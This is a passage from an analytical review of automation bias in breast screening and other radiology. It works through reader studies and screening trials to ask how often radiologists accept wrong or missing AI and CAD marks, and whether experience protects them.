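The radiologists spent about as long on each case as before, but more of that time on the lesions and less on the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved, so Gommers and colleagues describe the search as more efficient, which is fair when the software marks the right places. But the same habit could lead radiologists to miss a cancer that the software did not mark, and we cannot tell from averages over all the cases how often that happened.

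A narrower search does not seem inevitable. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers took longer when marks were on the screen from the start, but they found the lesions sooner. The researchers note that gaze changed differently than in the Dutch study.

Both mechanisms probably operate. Readers have described reinterpretation, and eye trackers have recorded a narrower search, but it is unclear how many missed cancers each mechanism causes. Eye tracking could help to answer this for cancers that readers miss only when they use the software. It would suggest a failed search if the reader never looked near the cancer, and reinterpretation if the reader looked there for a second or more.

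### How far a missing prompt should lower suspicion

Some reassurance from a missing prompt is justified, and Bayes' rule gives the right amount:

odds of cancer after seeing no prompt = odds before × (share of cancers with no prompt / share of healthy cases with no prompt)

If the software either marks a cancer correctly or places no prompt at all, the fraction is the software's (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Older CAD often marked a cancer case only in the wrong place, which makes the share of cancers with no prompt smaller than 1 − sensitivity, so one has to count the unmarked cases directly.

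In the 2004 experiment, nine of the 30 cancers and 18 of the 30 healthy cases were unmarked, so a missing prompt multiplied the odds of cancer by 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. For current software, Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a US evaluation in which an AI tool had a sensitivity of 74.4% and a specificity of 86.3% when only "elevated risk" counted as positive. Counting "intermediate risk" as well raised sensitivity to 94.0%, but the tool then flagged 41.8% of women, which implies a specificity of about 58%. The table treats a negative result from this tool as a missing prompt. Its last three columns show how a missing prompt should change three initial estimates of the chance of cancer: 0.9% (the average woman in English screening), 10% (a doubtful finding) and 50% (a strong suspicion).

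| Software | Odds multiplied by | 0.9% becomes | 10% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker on the 2004 test set | 0.50 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| Current tool, only elevated risk positive | 0.30 | 0.3% | 3% | 23% |
| Current tool, intermediate risk also positive | 0.10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

A missing prompt should change the reader's decision only when a finding is doubtful. If the mammogram looks normal, the reader would not have recalled the woman anyway, and a strong suspicion should still lead to a recall with any of these tools. If a reader recalls women whose chance of cancer is above 2%, the boundary between "probably benign" and "suspicious" in BI-RADS, then a 10% suspicion still justifies a recall in the first two rows but not in the third. A reader who followed the third row correctly would drop many doubtful findings and occasionally miss a cancer as a result.

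The calculation assumes that the software is as likely to miss this cancer as any other, which overstates its sensitivity when the finding is hard to judge. Suppose that, when only elevated risk counts as positive, the software misses 50% of the cancers that look doubtful to a reader, rather than the overall 26%. The multiplier is then 0.5 / 0.863 = 0.58, and a 10% suspicion should fall to 6%, not 3%. A reader who uses the software's overall sensitivity will therefore be too reassured about the findings on which they most want help.

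False prompts also affect how readers learn to use the software. Alberdi and colleagues argue that there were so many false prompts that readers could learn more from the absence of prompts than from their presence. The counts from the UK trial support this. The ImageChecker left only 21 of the 120 healthy cases unmarked, so even if it had marked every cancer, a prompt somewhere on a mammogram would have raised the odds of cancer by a factor of only 1.2. The absence of any prompt cut the odds roughly in half. Readers who had worked this out from experience would have been right to pay more attention to a missing prompt than to a typical prompt. Alberdi and colleagues point out that telling readers to ignore missing prompts altogether means asking them to discard useful information.

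Whether the readers in the 2004 experiment overreacted depends on the setting. Compared with the unaided group, their recall rate was 25 percentage points lower for unmarked cancers and 6 points lower for unmarked healthy cases. In the test set this was a poor trade-off, since each reader missed about two more cancers and avoided about one false recall.

If the same percentages applied to 1,000 women in English screening, where nine have cancer, readers would miss 0.7 more cancers (9 × 0.30 × 0.25) and make about 36 fewer false recalls (991 × 0.60 × 0.06). The women they no longer recalled would have had a 1.9% chance of cancer on average, just under the 2% boundary. The percentages would probably not carry over unchanged from a test set to real screening, but a habit that seems reckless in an enriched test set could be defensible in practice.

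### Why readers and software miss the same cancers

Readers and software can often miss the same cancer without either influencing the other. Engineers know this problem from systems that run two different programs on one calculation and compare the results. The second program gives less protection than one would expect from its error rate, because some inputs are difficult for both. Alberdi and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a reader using CAD.

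For any one cancer, let *m* be the chance that the software misses it and *r* the chance that a randomly chosen reader misses it unaided. If neither has seen the other's result, the chance that both miss this cancer is *m* × *r*. Averaging over all cancers gives

chance that both miss = (average *m* × average *r*) + covariance of *m* and *r*

The covariance is positive when the cancers that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for readers. Suppose that half of all cancers are easy and half are hard, and that the reader and the software each miss 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each then misses 25% of all cancers. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss 6.25% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated only within each group, they both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the easy cancers and 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the hard ones, or 10.25% overall. The covariance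 is the difference, 4 percentage points.

The UK trial shows that the covariance can be large with real readers. Without CAD, readers made 2,994 decisions about cancers and missed 741 (24.7%). The software's miss rate across the same decisions was 25.0%. If the misses had been unrelated, the reader and the software would both have missed the cancer in about 185 decisions (6.2%). Both missed it in 427 (14.3%), so the covariance was about 8 percentage points, larger than the product of the two miss rates. The software missed 14% of the cancers that readers recalled unaided, but 58% of those they did not.

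The shared misses also limit how much the software can help. Alberdi and colleagues calculate that those 427 misses would have remained even if readers had recalled every correctly prompted cancer and never given up a correct decision because of a wrong or missing prompt. CAD could therefore have raised their sensitivity by at most 10.5 percentage points.

When readers do see the output, acceptance adds a third term to the formula, equal to the software's miss rate multiplied by the readers' excess error rate on the cancers it misses. In the trial, the reader and the software both missed the cancer in 445 decisions with CAD, only 18 more than without it, a difference small enough to be chance. These shared misses made up 14.9% of decisions. Unrelated misses would account for about 6.2 points of that, shared difficulty for 8.1, and acceptance for at most 0.6. If the excess error rate had been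 32 points, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the third term would have been about 8 points.

For the same reason, a tool's average sensitivity is a poor guide to how much it will help. Suppose the software in the example with easy and hard cancers missed 45% of the easy cancers and 5% of the hard ones. Its average miss rate would still be 25%, but the share of cancers missed by both the reader and the software would fall from 10.25% to 2.25%. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that designers should tune software to detect the cancers readers tend to miss, even if its overall accuracy does not improve.

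### What readers must gain on the other cancers

Readers who lose sensitivity on the cancers that the software misses can still come out ahead if they gain enough on the rest. The gain they need to break even is

required gain = loss on missed cancers × software's miss rate / (1 − software's miss rate)

If the software misses 10% of cancers and readers' detection rate for those falls by 32 percentage points, their detection rate for the rest must rise by 32 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 3.6 points, to compensate. Among 10,000 women at the English rate, there would be 90 cancers. The software would miss nine of them, and readers would miss about three of those nine because of the software. To make up for this, they would have to find about three more of the other 81.

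The required gain rises quickly as the software gets worse. The table also shows the result for a loss of 21 points, which was the loss for unmarked cancers in the 2004 experiment after the researchers removed the six that were probably invisible.

| Cancers missed by the software | Gain needed if readers lose 32 points | Gain needed if readers lose 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
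| 10% | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 25% | 10.7 points | 7.0 points |

A gain of 10.7 points may be out of reach, because readers already find most of the cancers that the software marks. In the UK trial, readers working unaided missed only 14% of the correctly marked cancers, so to gain that much they would have had to use the prompts to find three quarters of the ones they had missed. They gained less than two points, which avoided a net loss only because they lost so little on the cancers that the software missed.

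A loss of 32 points is probably too pessimistic for most software in ordinary use. The unaided readers in that experiment recalled 71% of the cancers that the software missed, compared with 43% in the UK trial, so they had more correct decisions to lose. If readers in the UK trial gave up the same proportion of their correct decisions (32 out of 71, or 45%), they would lose about 19 points. With software that misses 10% of cancers, they would then need a gain of only 2.1 points.

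The calculation also treats all cancers as equally important and leaves out false recalls, which became less common with the software in some of these experiments. In the Dutch study, overall sensitivity was 5.5 points higher with AI, so the radiologists probably gained more on the cancers that the software marked than they lost on the others. With a p-value of 0.06, however, the improvement could be due to chance.

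## What screening trials show and what their averages hide

Studies of live screening count the cancers readers find and the women they recall, with and without software. They avoid the artificial conditions of reader studies, but nearly all report a single average that combines the cancers the software marked with those it didn't. Older CAD left that average roughly unchanged and current software has raised it, but readers could be accepting machine errors in either case.

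### Older CAD in everyday screening

A 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues, summarised in NEJM Clinician, followed 222,135 women at 43 US sites from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the sites started using CAD during that time. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false recalls per 1,000 women without cancer, and the share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. These figures and the study's overall rate of 5.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms imply that the seven sites found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both before and after they adopted CAD.

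Gilbert, Astley and colleagues tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They randomly assigned 31,057 women in England to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, with 28 of every 30 assigned to both. Among the women who had both, double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with CAD found 198. Double reading led to the recall of 3.4% of the women, and a single reader using CAD recalled 3.9%.

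Double reading and single reading with CAD both found 170 of the cancers. Double reading found another 29 that single reading with CAD missed, and single reading with CAD found 28 that double reading missed. The total of 227 leaves out any cancer that both methods missed, so both look more sensitive than they were. Some of the disagreement must come from different people reading the images. The trial had no group with one reader and no CAD, so it cannot show how the prompts changed anyone's decisions.

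*Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled ten studies that added CAD to a single reader in routine screening and 17 that added a second human reader. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the ratio to single reading, where 1 means no change.

| Added to a single reader | Cancers detected | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
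| CAD | 0.96 to 1.13 | 1.09 to 1.12 |
| Second reader, with arbitration | 1.02 to 1.15 | 0.92 to 0.96 |

Taylor and Potts prefer a second reader to CAD, and the recall rates are a good reason to do so, although the effect on recall varied a lot between studies. Detection is a weaker reason, because the confidence interval for CAD includes both no effect and a gain of 13%, which is close to the upper limit for a second reader.

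### Radiologists who worked with and without CAD

The studies that Taylor and Potts pooled came mostly from the years when radiologists were still getting used to CAD. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) covered a later period, 2003 to 2009, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms that US radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used CAD, 82 never did, and 107 sometimes did.

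| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% | 0.81 (0.60 to 1.10) |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.11) |
| Sensitivity, the 107 who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% | 0.53 (0.29 to 0.97) |
| Specificity, the 107 who worked both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% | 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05) |

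Across all the radiologists, sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly between readings with and without CAD, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both cases. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change these results, so unfamiliarity with the tool does not explain them.

The comparison within the 107 is more worrying. The odds ratio of 0.53 means that the odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with CAD. At a sensitivity of 89.6%, a radiologist finds 8.6 cancers for each one missed. Multiplying those odds by 0.53 gives 4.6, a sensitivity of about 82%. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 71% and 89%, so the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

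The estimate is also based on a small number of missed cancers. These radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, those mammograms would include about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists would have missed about 24.

Comparing each radiologist's results with and without CAD removes differences in experience and skill, which Lehman and colleagues could not otherwise control for, but it does not make the two groups of women comparable. The radiologists typically used CAD at some of their workplaces and not at others, and they may have used it more often for difficult cases. Lehman and colleagues warn that this subgroup result needs caution.

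In *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (Group Health Research Institute, 2015), Lehman suggests that radiologists may rely too much on CAD and ignore suspicious lesions that it leaves unmarked. This would fit the reader studies of unmarked cancers, but the published results cannot confirm it because they do not separate the cancers that CAD marked from those it missed.

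### Current software in live screening

The best evidence on current software comes from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The full results, in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), show a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

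Most of this gain reflects extra cancers found at screening, rather than fewer cancers appearing afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. Interval cancers, which come to light after a negative screen, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000 during follow-up, from 1.76 to 1.55, and that difference could easily be chance. The rest of the extra cancers found at screening might have appeared later, or might never have caused harm.

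MASAI also tested a way of assigning readers, in which the software's scores decided whether one or two people read each mammogram. This cut the reading workload by 44%. If the software gives a cancer a low score and the only reader misses it, the low score may have reassured that reader, or a second reader might have caught the cancer. The trial's results cannot separate these explanations, because no group had the marks and scores without also using the scores to assign readers.

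Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to use a viewer with AI. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal". Its "safety net" alerted a reader who had judged a mammogram normal when the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the reader to reconsider.

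In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025) recorded each radiologist's decision before and after the AI output appeared. The study took place in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

| Study | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two readers with AI, against two without | 6.4 against 5.0 | 2.2% against 2.0% (interim analysis) |
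| PRAIM, adjusted | Two readers, at least one with AI, against two without | 6.7 against 5.7 | 3.7% against 3.8% |
| AI-STREAM | The same breast radiologist after and before seeing AI | 5.7 against 5.0 | 4.5% in both |

More recently, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 examinations with an AI-driven workflow.

The Korean study shows that the radiologists did not accept all of the software's misses. They found 140 cancers with AI, while the software alone found 128, so it had missed at least 12 of the 140. Chang and colleagues report only a net gain of 17 cancers over unaided reading. They do not say whether radiologists found any cancers unaided and then dropped them after seeing the software's output.

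Readers can also give the software too little weight. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial of about 55,000 women, the software acted as an additional reader, and radiologists discussed every mammogram that any reader had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the software had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. That is about ten cancers per 1,000 women flagged only by the software and five per 1,000 flagged only by one radiologist, even though the radiologists recalled the software's group at about a third of the rate. They may have distrusted the software, or the signs it picked up may have been harder for people to see.

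### How losses disappear into an average

Gains on the cancers that the software marks can offset losses on those it misses, so very different combinations of gains and losses can give the same overall result. In these hypothetical examples, the overall change is the gain minus the loss, each weighted by the share of cancers it applies to.

| Share of cancers marked | Gain on marked cancers | Loss on missed cancers | Change in overall sensitivity |
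|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 75% | 7 points | 21 points | 0 points |
| 90% | 6.4 points | 0 points | +5.8 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 32 points | +5.8 points |

In the first row, the readers ignore the software. In the second, they no longer find a large share of the cancers the software misses, but they find just enough additional cancers elsewhere to make up for it. Both programmes have the same overall sensitivity, so a trial that reported only that figure would not show the difference between them. The third and fourth rows show the same comparison for a trial with a good result, like MASAI.

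Losses are particularly easy to overlook when the software rarely misses a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal". This is equivalent to readers accepting the software's error every time it tagged a cancer as normal. The estimated improvement in detection fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

Specificity can also stay the same while commission errors increase, if readers recall more of the healthy women whom the software wrongly flags but fewer of those it correctly passes. The identical specificity in the two MASAI groups therefore does not show that readers resisted the software's false alarms.

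### What a trial would have to report

PRAIM comes closest to reporting what readers did when the software was wrong. The software analysed every mammogram, including those in the control group, where readers could not see its output. It had therefore missed any cancer that readers found on a mammogram it tagged "normal". The unadjusted counts follow.

| Mammograms tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
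|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 8,032 (51.9 per 1,000) | 5,454 (50.9 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. One would expect such a shortfall if the "normal" tag led readers to miss cancers. But the safety net led readers to reconsider mammograms from 204 women who turned out to have cancer, although the second reader might have caught some of those anyway. The average effect could easily be positive even if readers accepted some of the machine's errors.

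The evidence for acceptance is weak, though. From the counts alone, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two cancer rates runs from 0.31 to 1.00, so chance could just about explain the difference. Readers in the AI group also recalled slightly more women with a "normal" tag, although they would be expected to recall fewer if the tag simply reassured them. Because readers chose their viewer for each mammogram, the women in the two groups may also have differed. Some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and switched to ordinary software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for this, but they did not adjust these counts.

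Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal", compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have cut their search short, or the images may have been easier. The study could not time the control group, so there is no way to tell.

A randomised trial could settle the matter by running the software in both groups and hiding its output in one. The researchers would follow all the women long enough to learn about cancers that everyone missed. They could then compare the share of the cancers missed by the software that readers found in each group, and the difference would give the excess error rate for omission errors. For commission errors, they would compare recall rates among the healthy women whom the software wrongly flagged. The software would have to affect only what readers see, not how many of them read each case.

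Even a trial as large as MASAI would give imprecise estimates. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening, found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. If the same was true in MASAI, each group had between 85 and 90 cancers without the top score. Assuming readers find about 40% of such cancers, the estimated effect of showing them the AI's output would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The margin for the difference in that effect between the more experienced half of the readers and the less experienced half would be about 30 points, so the trial could detect only a very large effect of experience.

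None of these studies breaks down readers' responses to the software's errors by experience. Lehman and colleagues lacked data on experience, and the radiologists in the English trial of single reading with CAD were all highly experienced. Chang and colleagues compare breast specialists with general radiologists, but only on average results. *Augmentation or erosion?* correctly notes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from small or non-randomised studies. This is not very reassuring, because the randomised trials have not published the figures that would reveal such harm.

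CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a programme that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, more than six times as many as MASAI. A trial of that size could cut that 30-point margin to about 12, provided the researchers record each reader's experience and the software's output for every woman.

### Whether enriched test sets explain the laboratory results

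Reader studies report what readers decide when the software is wrong, but their test sets contain a higher share of cancers than ordinary screening, which may exaggerate the effect of the software's errors. If seeing many cancers makes unaided readers more willing to recall, they will catch more of the cancers that the software misses, and so have more correct decisions that they could abandon after seeing the software's output.

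The experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gives this objection some support. The three radiologists read the 758 old mammograms unaided, then read them again with AI six weeks later.

| Reading | Cancers flagged, out of 379 | Healthy women flagged, out of 379 | Correct decisions, out of 758 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 | 605 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 307 | 124 | 562 |
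| Study radiologists with AI | 284 | 53 | 610 |
| Software alone | 261 | 15 | 625 |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it, and recalled 16 that they had missed without it. Overall, they recalled 23 fewer cancers with AI than without it, but still 52 more than the original readers had in live screening. The software's threshold came from ordinary screening, and seeing its output moved the radiologists back towards ordinary standards. Part of the apparent harm in this experiment may therefore be the software correcting an eagerness to recall that the test set had created.

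The individual readings show the same shift. After seeing the AI output, but before the consensus discussions, the first and second readers together changed 168 decisions from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Of the 168 women, 57 had cancer. Nearly all the changes involved images the readers had first rated 3 out of 5, where a small loss of suspicion is enough to reverse the decision. The second reader reversed 41% of positive decisions and the first reader 21%, but the paper is inconsistent about which of the two was more experienced.

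Still, enrichment cannot be the whole explanation. A reader study uses the same test set for the aided and unaided readings, so a high share of cancers should make readers more willing to recall in both. Enrichment can magnify the software's influence, but it cannot by itself make the two readings differ. It also does not explain why, in the 2004 experiment with older CAD, the gap between readers with and without prompts was much wider for unmarked cancers than for correctly marked ones.

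Readers could even be more likely to accept a given software error in ordinary screening than in a test set. In PRAIM's control group, readers found one cancer for every 4,300 mammograms that the software had tagged "normal". A radiologist who so rarely sees the software miss a cancer has little reason to keep checking for its mistakes. Test sets may therefore overstate how many cancers could be missed because of software errors, but understate how readily readers defer to the software in practice.

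Researchers would need the same readers to assess the same cancers, with and without AI, in one set where cancer is common and another where it is rare to separate these effects. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used different readers in the two settings, and none of them used AI at the ordinary cancer rate.

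## Whether years of experience protect readers

The screening trials have not reported how junior and senior readers respond to the software's errors, so the evidence on seniority (years of practice or professional grade) comes from reader studies. In most of these studies, junior readers followed wrong output more often than senior readers did. But some had only three or five senior readers, and one of the best known had no unaided reading for comparison. The evidence that seniority helps is much stronger for false alarms than for missed findings.

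### Accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the Cologne experiment, in which 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers had chosen, but the radiologists believed an AI product had produced it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

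The table combines these results with details of the readers' experience from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 15.2 years |
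| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Absolute drop | 59.9 points | 56.5 points | 36.8 points |
| Relative drop | 75% | 69% | 45% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The team had expected wrong suggestions to affect less experienced readers, but *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, quotes Dratsch as surprised by the effect on the very experienced.

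Five readers is a small group, but the difference is probably not just chance variation between people. Rough 95% confidence intervals for accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, based on the spread within each group, are 34% to 57% for the very experienced readers, 17% to 33% for the moderately experienced, and 10% to 29% for the inexperienced. The moderately experienced group had nearly twice as many years of experience as the inexperienced group, but only eight more months of reading mammograms, and its accuracy was only five percentage points higher. Practice at reading mammograms may therefore matter more than years in the profession.

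A bigger problem is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge. The drop in the table therefore combines three things:

drop = gain from correct suggestions + extra difficulty of the cases with wrong suggestions + loss from wrong suggestions

Only the last term is acceptance of a machine error. Suppose the two sets of cases were equally difficult and that, without aid, inexperienced readers would have rated 45% of them correctly and very experienced readers 70%. The two percentages are hypothetical, but the rest of the table follows from the published results.

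| | Inexperienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a correct suggestion | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Correct unaided (hypothetical) | 45% | 70% |
| Correct with a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Gain from correct suggestions | 34.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Loss from wrong suggestions | 25.2 points | 24.5 points |

In this scenario, wrong suggestions reduce the number of correct ratings by about the same amount in both groups. The beginners' accuracy drops further only because correct suggestions helped them more. Something like this seems quite likely, because beginners with five months' experience of reading mammograms would hardly have matched the veterans without help. The beginners also doubted their own rating skills, giving them a median score of two out of ten and the AI's nine. If both groups would instead have rated 80% correctly without help, wrong suggestions would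 have lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points for the beginners and 35 for the veterans. We cannot tell from the experiment which scenario is closer to the truth.

Even in the first scenario, the switch rate would show that veterans were harder to sway. Beginners would have abandoned at least 56% of the ratings they would have got right unaided (25.2 out of 45), compared with at least 35% for veterans. However, the excess error rate would show no benefit to patients.

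Scoring the exact category also gives only a rough idea of what would happen to the patient. A reader who accepts a 5 instead of a 4 still sends the woman for a biopsy. Conversely, in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists), the residents changed their management plan to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right BI-RADS category. An experiment that recorded only the category would have counted these cases as successes.

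### Comparisons with unaided reading

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. Three were residents with no more than a year in radiology, three were fully qualified radiologists, and three were neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nervous system. Each read every scan once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. When using the software, they had to look at its marks before the original images.

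Ten of the scans had a false alarm. In five, the software marked a harmless loop in a blood vessel, and in the rest it marked the funnel-shaped start of a small artery or a small branch. Each group had three readers, which gave 30 readings of false alarms per group.

| Readings of false alarms, out of 30 | Residents | Qualified radiologists | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated unremarkable without AI | 19 (63.3%) | 18 (60.0%) | 19 (63.3%) |
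| Rated unremarkable with AI | 7 (23.3%) | 14 (46.7%) | 19 (63.3%) |
| Follow-up recommended without AI | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Follow-up recommended with AI | 22 | 12 | 9 |
| Excess error rate for follow-up | +40 points | +3 points | −7 points |

The residents accepted many of the false alarms, while the neuroradiologists accepted almost none on balance. All three groups did about equally well on these images without AI, so differences in unaided performance cannot explain this result, though they might explain the one in Cologne.

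"Unremarkable" was the lowest of four ratings, and the second lowest still meant that an aneurysm was unlikely. If only the top two ratings count as a diagnosis, the residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they recommended follow-up for nearly as many findings as they rated above "unremarkable" (22 versus 23 with AI, 10 versus 11 without), so a slight doubt was apparently enough for them to order another scan.

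The residents also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the other two groups already found at least 94% of the aneurysms unaided. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people scanned have an aneurysm and that the software has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Among 1,000 people, it would then mark about 18 of the 20 aneurysms and raise about 162 false alarms. If the changes in the experiment carried over to practice, residents would find about six more aneurysms (18 × 0.31) and recommend about 65 more unnecessary follow-ups (162 × 0.40). That could be a reasonable trade if the follow-up is another MRI scan, but less so if it leads to invasive tests.

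Each group had only three readers, so one unusual reader could strongly affect its result. At least two of the three residents must have changed their ratings to produce the net shift of 12, because each saw only ten false alarms. However, the statistical tests treat the 30 readings as independent, and they compare readings with and without AI within each group without testing whether the groups differ. The most senior readers were also the only neuroradiologists, so their specialist training may account for some of their resistance. Pesapane's breast imaging experiment, the subject of *AI can mislead radiologists*, showed a similar gradient but had only two readers per level.

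Senior readers might also behave differently outside an experiment. Two of the nine readers said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by the AI because of the legal risk, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues attribute such remarks to some of the more experienced readers. Another reader said referring doctors become uneasy about positive AI results, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. An experienced reader who correctly recognises a false alarm may therefore still order a follow-up scan, which has the same effect on the patient and the health service as believing the software.

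*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a smaller difference. In it, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They gave an initial answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

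| Change in accuracy after all AI feedback | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| AI wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

The qualified radiographers gained about as much as the students from correct output and lost less from wrong output, which is the pattern we would expect if experience protected readers from machine errors. They also said less often that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (19.3% of responses, compared with 32.7% for students).

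The accuracy figures are fragile, however. Each participant read only three examinations, and the final accuracy for wrong output comes from just 53 decisions by students and 39 by qualified radiographers. The researchers averaged accuracy across examinations. If we pool the decisions instead, the losses are 6.4 and 4.1 points, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.3. Also, the initial answers were about single images and the final ones about whole examinations, which usually include several images, so some of the change in accuracy may have nothing to do with the AI.

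### Relying less on correct and wrong output

A senior reader could avoid the machine's errors by recognising them or by paying less attention to the machine. A reader who pays less attention also loses some of the benefit when the machine is right. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured general reliance on the machine in pathology.

The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one type of DNA test.

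In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (about 7%), the AI was wrong and so was the participant, who had been correct without it. In another 29, the AI was right and the participant's wrong estimate became correct. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, although aided estimates were closer to the true percentages on average.

The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, not a switch rate. It also depends heavily on the 25% threshold, since moving from 27% to 24% could count as overturning a correct judgement but moving from 60% to 90% could not, however wrong the AI was. Some estimates near 25% would have crossed the threshold on a second reading without AI.

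Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether experience reduced these errors. Instead, they tested whether it reduced reliance, which they defined as

reliance = distance between aided and unaided estimates / (that distance + distance between aided estimate and AI's estimate)

The average score was 0.51, on a scale from 0 (kept the original estimate) to 1 (adopted the AI's). The study used a statistical model to estimate how the score varied with experience, in four bands (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15), and with confidence, on a five-point scale.

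| Difference between estimates | Change in reliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One experience band higher | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
| One point more confident when working unaided | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
| One point more confident when working with AI | +0.08 | +0.04 to +0.12 |

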